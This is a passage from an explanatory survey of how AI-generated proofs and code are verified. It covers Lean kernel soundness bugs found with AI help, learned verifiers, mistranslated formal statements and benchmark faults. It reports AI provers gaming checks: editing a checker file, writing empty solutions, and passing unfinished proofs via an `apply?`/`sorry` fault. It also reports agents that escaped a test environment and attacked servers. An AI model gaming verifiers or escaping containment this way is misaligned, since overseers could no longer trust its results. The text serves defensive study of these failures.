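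A stronger verifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that marked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The stronger judge agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, but the panel still rejected 15–28% of the criteria that this judge newly credited during training.

### Retraining the verifier

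Another approach is to update the verifier as the generator changes, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a cycle that retrains the process reward model on the latest generator's outputs. The cycle then limits how far the generator can move from that version before the next retraining, because the reward model's scores become less reliable as the outputs change.

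*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a second model to distinguish the generator's outputs from a set of demonstrations, and gives extra reward to outputs that resemble the demonstrations. The paper tests this method on an arithmetic game in which the generator can cheat by editing the file that checks its answers. Cheating remained rare and accuracy nearly matched training on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. This is probably because once cheating becomes common in the generator's outputs, the second model uses it to identify them, which lowers the reward for those outputs.

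Training the generator and verifier together can introduce new faults. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model in both roles and warns that the model may start writing empty solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong and so earn it full reward as a verifier. To prevent this, the paper trains the verifying role only on pairs with at least one correct solution. Running the programs against tests determines which solutions are correct, so this method too relies on a check that the learned verifier can't provide.

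## Can an AI prover get a false proof past a proof checker?

Unlike an ideal proof checker, Lean has faults, as programs do, and training finds whatever errors a verifier lets through. Several times in 2026, people working with AI models got Lean's kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. People disagree about how hard this will remain, whether anyone would notice, and whether an AI prover would do it without being asked.

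### Four layers

A verdict from Lean depends on four layers, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Layer | What it does | What a fault there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | fixes the axioms and rules of inference | make a false statement provable even with perfect software |
| Kernel | applies the rules to each proof | let through a proof that breaks the rules |
| Compiler, runtime and user interface | run the kernel and display the result | corrupt or misreport the kernel's verdict |
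| Evaluation script | decides what counts as a solved problem | give credit for an unfinished proof or a different theorem |

A flaw in the logic itself is the least worrying possibility. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier proofs that Lean's type theory is equiconsistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" (infinities so large that ZFC can't prove they exist). Equiconsistent means that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. They also prove that Lean's logic and this set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. An AI prover that derived a contradiction from Lean's rules alone would therefore have shown that a set theory logicians know well is inconsistent.

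The outer layers are much easier to fool. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel's reasoning. Ilunga's team had found it while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

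A misleading proof can pass even when no part of Lean is at fault. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes a file that makes the plus sign mean multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this because 1 × 0 is 0. The official tools of the time, including the list of axioms, did not reveal the change. An evaluation script therefore has to compare the submission with a trusted copy of the statement. SafeVerify, which checked AlphaProof Nexus's finished proofs, makes this comparison. According to its entry in Lean's package registry, it also replays the proofs through the kernel, in case code in the submission has tampered with Lean's record of what it has checked.

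### Credit for unfinished proofs

The best-documented case of an AI prover benefiting from a fault in Lean involves the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a result that would prove the current goal. In some circumstances, Lean 4.9.0 failed to report the `sorry` that stood in for a missing proof after this tactic, so the file compiled as if the proof were complete. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 disclosed that some of the 7-billion-parameter version's solutions to Putnam problems relied on this fault.

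The kernel had recorded that each of these theorems depended on the axiom behind `sorry`, so it had not certified them. Running `#print axioms` would have shown this dependency. The evaluation scripts wrongly treated a file as a finished proof if it compiled without a visible `sorry`.

In the audit that removed many of the DeepSeek model's apparent Putnam solutions, Vamshi and Yang found that the same pattern still worked in Lean 4.15.0. When they found a suspicious construction in a compiled proof, they deleted it and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. However, the model tried the pattern on only one of 200 physics problems, and it never compiled. They suspect that the model didn't know enough formal physics to write the surrounding code.

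Such a script is especially risky as a source of training rewards, but the remedy costs only one extra command per proof.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the summer of 2026, people found faults in the kernel itself. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the best-known case. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, the proposition that is never true and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

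The bug was in how the kernel handles nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler one. In some cases the translation dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that the underlying logic was sound.

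The independent checker nanoda does check that part of the definition, but a week-old version of it had also accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated fault. That version lacked a different check, so it accepted an expression hidden in the part that the official kernel didn't examine. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such faults.

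A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped, because its treatment of these types, including the fault, was copied from the official kernel.

According to release notes from Lean (2026), the fault could also defeat `comparator`, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people or systems that might cheat. In this respect it was worse than a kernel fault that the developers had fixed six days earlier, which did not affect `comparator`. Patrick Hulin had found that earlier fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already has cruder ways to cheat there, according to the same notes (Lean, 2026).

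Lean's ordinary input system would have rejected Kumar's invalid expression. The proof bypassed that system by using a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean builds the file, to pass the definition straight to the kernel. Some users therefore proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura disagreed because an attacker could also write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

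### Faults found with OpenAI's models

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. It found several other bugs in the kernel. In September, Lean (2026) released fixes for three more ways to prove `False`. Selsam had reported all three using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two different exploits.

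| Fix | Fault, in general terms | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | hostile code beside the kernel could get a false proof accepted | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | `comparator` unaffected |
| 28 July | part of some data types escaped checking | Kumar, with AI assistance | current nanoda unaffected; lean4lean had the same fault |
| By 1 August | several programming mistakes | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | nanoda caught them all |
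| 14 September | the answer to one comparison could depend on earlier ones | Selsam, with OpenAI models | nanoda caught both exploits |
| 14 September | the kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't classify a term | Selsam, with OpenAI models | nanoda also accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably unaffected |
| 14 September | an overflowing counter could corrupt memory | Selsam, with OpenAI models | checkers built without Lean's runtime unaffected |

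Only deliberately constructed input could trigger any of the September faults, so they posed little risk to mathematicians checking their own work. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source, and Lean's manual treats every unreviewed AI proof as untrusted.

The September release also added defences against faults that nobody had yet found. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new data type. Lean also refuses to build with old versions of the arithmetic library GMP, because bugs in those versions could make Lean's results unsound.

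### Large kernels and second opinions

Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson used the episode to argue that Lean's kernel does too much. He noted that several of Rocq's soundness faults also came from an elaborate feature built into its kernel. But he admitted that Isabelle has had soundness faults too, and that someone might find a monstrous one tomorrow.

He had said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. That claim soon looked weaker, because by 1 August the independent checker nanoda had caught every fault in OpenAI's first batch. Researchers had built these as test cases, though, and nobody had tried to pass them off as real theorems.

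Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel holds up better, and Lean's developers have moved some way towards it. Breitner always found the theory behind nested types plausible, but concedes that the bookkeeping makes mistakes more likely. In August he announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that constructs Lean's elaborate data types from five basic ones and proves that the constructed versions obey the same rules. Isabelle does something similar. Breitner's tool also caught both exploits of the September fault that involved comparisons.

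Lean's developers have encouraged other people to write checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing them, had 36 checkers by early December. Anyone can submit one. According to slides from Lean, disagreements between independent checkers expose faults that neither would reveal alone. The Arena's tests now include the Collatz exploit.

Using several checkers helps more when they differ from one another. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable fault in any given checker. If these chances are independent and the attacker can combine the faults in a single proof, the chance of fooling five checkers is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that all five share, the chance of fooling them rises to about 1%, and adding more checkers of the same kind hardly lowers it.

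The five kernels that ship with Lean share some of their design. lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Even separately written checkers can make the same mistake, as the September fault that also affected nanoda shows. In the case of the Collatz proof, a user with an outdated copy of nanoda had less protection than they thought.

### A checker with a proof of its own

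A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Breitner's first attempt, begun on 30 July, took a slightly different approach. He had Claude modify nanoda to justify each step of each check in a simpler logical system. This version could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. con-leche, which followed, instead relies on a single proof about the checker itself. That proof covers every input it could accept, so individual runs need no justification.

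The proof works by reading Lean's expressions as sets. Write [e] for the set that stands for an expression e. If e has type t, then its set must be an element of the set for t:

$$[e]\in[t]$$

If Lean simplifies e to e′, the two must stand for the same set, so [e] = [e′]. A proposition also stands for a set, which has one element if the proposition is true and none if it is false. For example, the earlier proof that q and p both hold must stand for an element of [q ∧ p], and such an element exists only if q and p are both true.

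The proposition `False` stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted an expression e as a proof of `False`, then [e] would be an element of the empty set, which is impossible. So con-leche can't accept such a proof, however an AI prover constructed it.

De Moura explains that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof, at least in the checking algorithm. con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

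Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because the official kernel checked the proof, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem it proves about con-leche is the right one.

con-leche also has to run on a real computer. Lean's compiler and runtime turn it into a working program, and the proof doesn't cover them. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to be present in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against this kind of fault. The command `lake check --paranoid` adds a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, where an ordinary version might carry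 on and return a wrong answer.

### The regress of trusting the checker

Using Lean's official kernel to check the proof that con-leche is sound is somewhat circular, because if the kernel had a fault, the proof might depend on it. Some checker always has to be trusted without being checked itself. In practice the risk seems small, since the known faults needed deliberately constructed inputs and other kernels can check the same proof.

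Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, distinguish the assumption that the checker follows the rules of its theory from the assumption that the theory is consistent. A faulty checker can accept an invalid proof even if the theory is consistent, and a correct checker can accept a valid proof of a false statement if the theory is inconsistent. No finite number of successful tests can establish either assumption, because the first covers every possible input to the checker and the second covers every possible proof in the theory.

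A proof can show that a checker is sound, but it needs assumptions of its own. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question, and so on without end. This is why con-leche's proof has to assume that its set theory is consistent.

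Kang and Kim still see a real gain from verification. It lets many proofs share one assumption about a theory that logicians have studied for about a century, where each new program would otherwise need its own assumption that nothing can go wrong. They also note that the official kernel has no proof of soundness. A proof about con-leche doesn't provide one, because con-leche is a different program.

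A soundness proof also has to be updated when the system changes. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that Carneiro proved an earlier version of Lean sound in 2019, but the proof no longer applied directly once Lean 4 had added new features. The paper concludes that developers need a process that prevents or corrects mistakes, and that rewriting a system and hoping to do better isn't enough. Carneiro is attempting this by verifying lean4lean. At the time of the Collatz episode, his work did not yet cover the data types where the fault lay, and de Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the fault. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

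Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic. Breitner reviews each change, makes the same change to con-leche and repairs its proof.

### Would an AI prover cheat without being asked?

All the kernel faults in the table came from people who used AI to look for faults or publicise one. In December 2025 Rute wrote that AI had rarely exploited Lean's quirks. A year later, after the wave of kernel faults, Breitner reported that he had not seen an agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

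The `apply?` case is a partial exception. Nobody asked DeepSeek's model to leave its proofs unfinished, yet it repeatedly produced files that got past the scripts, though not the kernel. The record doesn't show any plan to deceive, but a model doesn't need one, because training can reinforce a trick it first found by chance.

Critics of Lean's security mainly argue that reinforcement learning on Lean proofs puts enormous pressure on a system that was never meant to withstand attack. They point out that Lean was designed for people who want to prove things correctly, and that a source file can run almost any code while Lean builds it. If a generator finds a kernel exploit once in a billion attempts, a training run with 10 million problems and 64 attempts at each has a 47% chance of producing at least one, and each exploit gets the full reward.

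Events outside mathematics give this argument some weight. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then most of the agents had cheated to get the answer to their assigned task. But OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and switched off its usual safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what an ordinary theorem prover would do.

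Two specialists in formal methods have made a public bet of $256 on this question. One expects that within a year somebody will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes `comparator` but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find, even with at least two experienced Lean programmers examining the proof. The flaw could be an exploit or an error in the formal statement. The other specialist is betting against this. He or she also expects more soundness faults and more cheating, but doubts that the cheating would stay hidden.

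The argument that a false proof would be caught rests on the many ways to inspect a suspicious one. Lean can export a proof as a plain data file that runs no code, and programmers can examine every definition in it with their own tools. Exploits tend to be brittle, so one that gets past the kernel may fail another test. For example, the invalid definition from the Collatz proof produces an immediate error when written as ordinary Lean source. This argument is persuasive for a short proof but less so for one with tens of millions of lines, where a small exploit is much harder to find.

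### Repairing a kernel and repairing a learned verifier

A kernel fault can do more damage than a typical error by a learned verifier. A learned verifier may be prone to accepting certain kinds of wrong proof, but a single kernel exploit that yields `False` lets a prover "prove" any statement. The exploit is also easier to detect because it works on every statement. A developer can mix statements known to be false into the problems, and an accepted proof of any of them shows that something has gone wrong.

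Once someone finds a kernel fault, the developers can trace it to a particular missing check, correct it and add a test to keep it from returning. They can also work out who is affected. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry for the Collatz fault in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 and one test release of the next version as affected. Anyone who relied on those versions can recheck their stored proofs with a corrected kernel. For example, Sutherland compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Lean 4.33.1, which came out before the September fixes, but also checked the exported proof with con-leche.

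A learned verifier has no comparable fix. When NVIDIA's three models all gave full marks to an olympiad proof that deserved none, there was no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can add such a proof to the training data, but retraining may change the model's verdicts on other proofs in unpredictable ways, so the developer has to measure both error rates again. Rerunning the new model on old proofs may catch some earlier mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones.

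## Does the checked statement say what was meant?

Even a kernel without faults certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author had in mind. Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, on the blog Xena, takes only two lines of Lean and looks right at first glance. In ordinary notation, it is the claim that

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers }a,b,c,n\text{ with }n\geq 3.$$

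Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it.

This slip does limited damage, since a sound checker rejects every attempt to prove a false statement. A slip in the other direction can make a hard theorem trivial. Suppose someone remembers to exclude zero, but writes that the equation fails for some n instead of for every n:

$$\text{for all positive }a,b,c\text{ there is an }n\geq 3\text{ with }a^n+b^n\neq c^n.$$

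If the equation fails at n = 3, there is nothing more to prove. If instead a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so

$$a^4+b^4<c\,a^3+c\,b^3=c^4,$$

and the equation fails at n = 4. The kernel would be right to accept this short proof, but it has almost nothing to do with the theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Such slips are overrepresented among the statements an AI prover solves, because it solves easy problems more often than hard ones. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 translated statements are mistranslated in a way that makes them easy. If the prover solves 90% of those and 3% of the other 950, Lean accepts about 74 proofs, and 45 of them, or about 60%, prove the wrong thing, even though only 5% of the statements were mistranslated.

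*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recounts that Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the question Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Weaker, stronger and different statements

A formal statement is weaker than the original if it adds a condition or narrows the conclusion, and proving it does not prove the original. A statement that drops a condition is stronger, and proving it also proves the original. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, illustrates this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds when a and b are at least 0. Requiring both to be at least 1 weakens the statement, while requiring only that a + b be at least 0 strengthens it. The stronger statement also covers cases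 such as a = 10 and b = −1, where the left side is the square root of −10. Lean gives this root the value 0, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5 and is true only because of that convention.

Such default values are a common source of mistranslation, because Lean functions must return something for every input.

| Expression | Value in Lean | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, as natural numbers | 0 | subtraction stops at zero |
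| 2/0 | 0 | default value |
| √(−10), as a real number | 0 | default value |
| 12^(1/7), if Lean reads 1/7 as a natural number | 1 | 1/7 rounds down to 0, and 12⁰ = 1 |

The last of these turned up while Mickus was working with a DeepSeek model on a project to find faster ways of multiplying large integers. The project's platform listed ten goals and marked five as proved. Mickus and Petkevičius judged that three of the five proofs covered the full claim, while the other two covered only particular numerical cases. On one of the open goals, the DeepSeek model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none brought the goal closer. Two used the wrong data layout because the model had misunderstood what the number 1,152 counted. A single auditor made these judgements, so others might judge some cases differently.

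### Faults in the benchmarks

In June 2026 Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five benchmarks that developers use to compare Lean provers. Their programs searched 13 versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, for patterns that often signal a mistake, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The search produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample to the statement.

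| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244–488 each | 37–193 each | 0–13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These totals aren't error rates, because versions of the same benchmark overlap, so one fault can count several times, and many of the unproven findings are false alarms. Half of the proven faults involve axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything, because 199 of the 208 proven faults in ProverBench are of this kind. The totals can also miss faults, since a program can't detect when a sensible, provable statement isn't the one its author wanted.

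The Lean version of one CombiBench problem contained an impossible condition. It described N as the smallest period of a pattern by requiring that no smaller natural number be a period. But 0 always counts as a period, since shifting a pattern by zero places changes nothing, so no positive N qualifies. Because anything follows from contradictory conditions, a prover could prove the statement without doing any combinatorics.

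Sometimes the original problem is wrong, and a faithful translation would preserve the mistake. A ProverBench problem gives the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of x and u = y − 2x, but swaps the two. The equation rearranges to u² − 3x² = 1, so the solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, not from x + u√3.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems whose original statements were unprovable, and neither of the two provers they tried solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores. Papers often omit the version of miniF2F used, so small differences between published scores may come from the statements rather than the provers.

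### What Lean checked in OpenAI's October release

The 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 cover 372 mathematical problems. Published counts of Lean-checked results vary widely, mostly because people counted different things. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on 8 October that Lean had checked the main result of 162 papers, or 22%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. The two counts nearly agree if the 42% is a share of problems rather than papers, since 42% of 372 is 156.

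Buzzard's figures from 12 November are higher, at around 45% of the papers and 290 theorems, because they include papers with any Lean code. The number may also have grown, since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had promised further formalisations.

For roughly 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. For the other theorems, about 250, the code at least attempts to state the main result, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that those statements matched the papers.

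The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day had no Lean code, but this is weaker evidence for formal checking than it seems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, so there was only one independent mistake. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake would probably have occurred in one of those even if formal checking made no difference.

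A newer release has the same gap between paper and code. In December OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but a different notion of which functions are smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which doesn't follow from the checked theorem.

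### A proved theorem with a different written proof

A formal statement can be exactly right even when the accompanying paper contains a different proof. The best-documented example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Its Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives the main theorem in two forms. The first is that, in unbounded space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar theorem for flows that are periodic in space. Both are among the alternatives in the official description of the prize problem.

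Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with OpenAI's written proof and found that they diverge. One lemma in the paper concerns an operator N that differentiates a function F in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. It bounds the result of undoing N, along with its first m derivatives, by the derivatives of F:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\leq C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

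The closest results in the Lean code need one more derivative:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\leq K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The difference comes from how the two proofs sum the waves that make up F. For each derivative of F that a proof may use, the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks by another power of |k|. Undoing N removes one power of this decay, and taking m derivatives of the result removes m more. This leaves the written proof with terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, and their sum is finite because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative and sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Its bound is weaker but still enough for the main theorem.

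A second, deeper mismatch occurs in a step towards showing that two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and its proof relies on other inequalities. Neither version is simply a weaker form of the other.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't verify OpenAI's written proof. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. A mathematician can safely cite the theorem, but anyone who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

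The way AI systems produce such code makes mismatches likely. Given a correct formal statement and a written proof, the system drafts a Lean proof guided by the written one and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written proof, and if that proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance did not mean that the written proof was valid.

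### How much a reader has to check

The main reply to worries about mistranslation is that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. An August release from OpenAI included an index of its main theorems. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, notes that this gives a reader twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

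A reader doesn't have to check the lemmas inside a complete formal proof either. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that a strange or useless lemma can't make the final theorem false once the kernel has accepted the whole proof. The reader only has to check the final statement and every definition it depends on.

Those definitions can run to thousands of lines. Specialists can state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in one sentence. When Buzzard wrote in November, a proposed Lean version rested on more than 10,000 lines of new code, because Mathlib lacked several of the necessary concepts. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those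 of all 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

If each line of a definition had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, a nine-line statement would be wrong about once in 1,100 cases, and 5,600 lines would have a 43% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Trusted libraries reduce this burden. Experts review Mathlib's definitions and many people use them, so errors have a good chance of being found. Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so `comparator` could match the proof to it. The preferred problems for Lean's public leaderboard need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib's. But relying on libraries favours well-developed areas of mathematics, and a mistaken definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that uses it.

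The best test of a new definition is often to prove things that should follow from it. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound checker would reject any proof of it.

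However, this tests the list in only one direction. If the formal theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, it stays true even if the list includes too much. At the extreme, a definition that accidentally fitted every group would make the classification trivial. Further theorems could rule this out, for instance by showing that each sporadic group, as defined, has the known number of elements. Like software tests, such theorems can expose mistakes, but no finite set of them guarantees that a definition captures what people mean.

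### Models as judges of a translation

People can't read every statement when AI systems translate thousands of them, so developers have turned to learned judges. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model compares each Lean statement with its source and either approves it or sends it back for redrafting. The system locks approved statements before the prover starts work. This keeps the prover from weakening them, but it can't correct a mistake that the reviewing model missed. According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the core failure of large-scale translation is an unfaithful statement that still compiles, because the kernel can't detect it.

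Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well such judges work. They asked models whether each of 92 pairs of ordinary and formal statements contained each of six types of error, for 552 decisions in all. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct, and its overall accuracy was 54.6%. From these figures, it must have raised a false alarm in about half the decisions where there was no error. The judges did best on missing conditions and mismatched definitions, and worst on Lean code that subtly misrepresents the original claim. Models were more reliable when they only had to decide whether a specific warning from the checking programs was justified. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83% of the time on this task.

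In the terms used for other verifiers, GPT-5.2 had a false acceptance rate of about 9% and a true acceptance rate of about 48%. Suppose a system like LeanFlow used a judge with these rates to give each draft a single overall verdict. If half the drafts were faithful, 84% of the approved drafts would be faithful. If a concept were so hard to express that only one draft in ten was faithful, that share would drop to 37%, and further redrafting wouldn't raise it.

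Newer models are better in some respects. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a tool that matches papers with Lean code. Of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be fully formalised, 17.9% were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes, but recognised only 52.4% of the statements that really were formalised. A judge this strict is a useful filter because people can review what it rejects, but they would still have a lot to review.

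Models can also help find mismatches once someone knows where to look. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to identify each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies, but it had been told which passage might be mistranslated. Another idea is to have a model translate the Lean code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation may be unfaithful too, so somebody has to check both it and the comparison.

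They also prove that no program can reliably decide whether an arbitrary mathematical text has a faithful translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if such an n exists. No such n exists for the equation x + y = n in natural numbers, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity. For more complicated equations, deciding whether n exists is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The result covers every conceivable text, so it doesn't show that mistakes are common in the texts people actually write. No known method lets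 human translators avoid this limit either.

Meta's attempt to translate whole textbooks is better evidence of current practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 of them into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues report that members of the Lean community soon disputed this. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a reader who went through that book found no accurate formalisations. Another reader found that the algebraic geometry translation had succeeded on exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. Short statements are also much less help when checking a library than when checking a single theorem, because people may use any of the 45,000 declarations and so have to check them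 all.

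## Program code: tests, learned graders and correctness proofs

Developers can check AI-written code by running tests, having a trained model review it, or requiring a proof that it meets a formal specification. A function that sorts a list of numbers is short enough to illustrate all three methods.

### One sorting function, three checks

Suppose the task is to return the numbers in a list in ascending order, and a generator submits this Python function:

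```
def sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The test suite checks that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], that [5] stays the same and that the empty list stays empty. The function passes all three tests, but `set` throws away repeated values, so the function turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] instead of the correct [1, 2, 2].

A learned grader evaluates the function without running it. A good grader would detect that `set` removes repeats and give a low score. It might miss the same error in the middle of a thousand-line change, especially if there were a comment beside it that the input never contains repeats.

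A proof covers every possible list, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. An obvious specification is that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and Lean accepts the proof:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
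```

The specification also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, and it has to count repeats:

$$\text{count}(v,\text{output})=\text{count}(v,\text{input})\quad\text{for every number }v.$$

For the input [2, 1, 2] and v = 2, the left side equals 1 and the right side equals 2, so nobody can prove the Python function correct. If the specification required only that every number in one list appear somewhere in the other, the function would satisfy it.

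### How often tests accept wrong code

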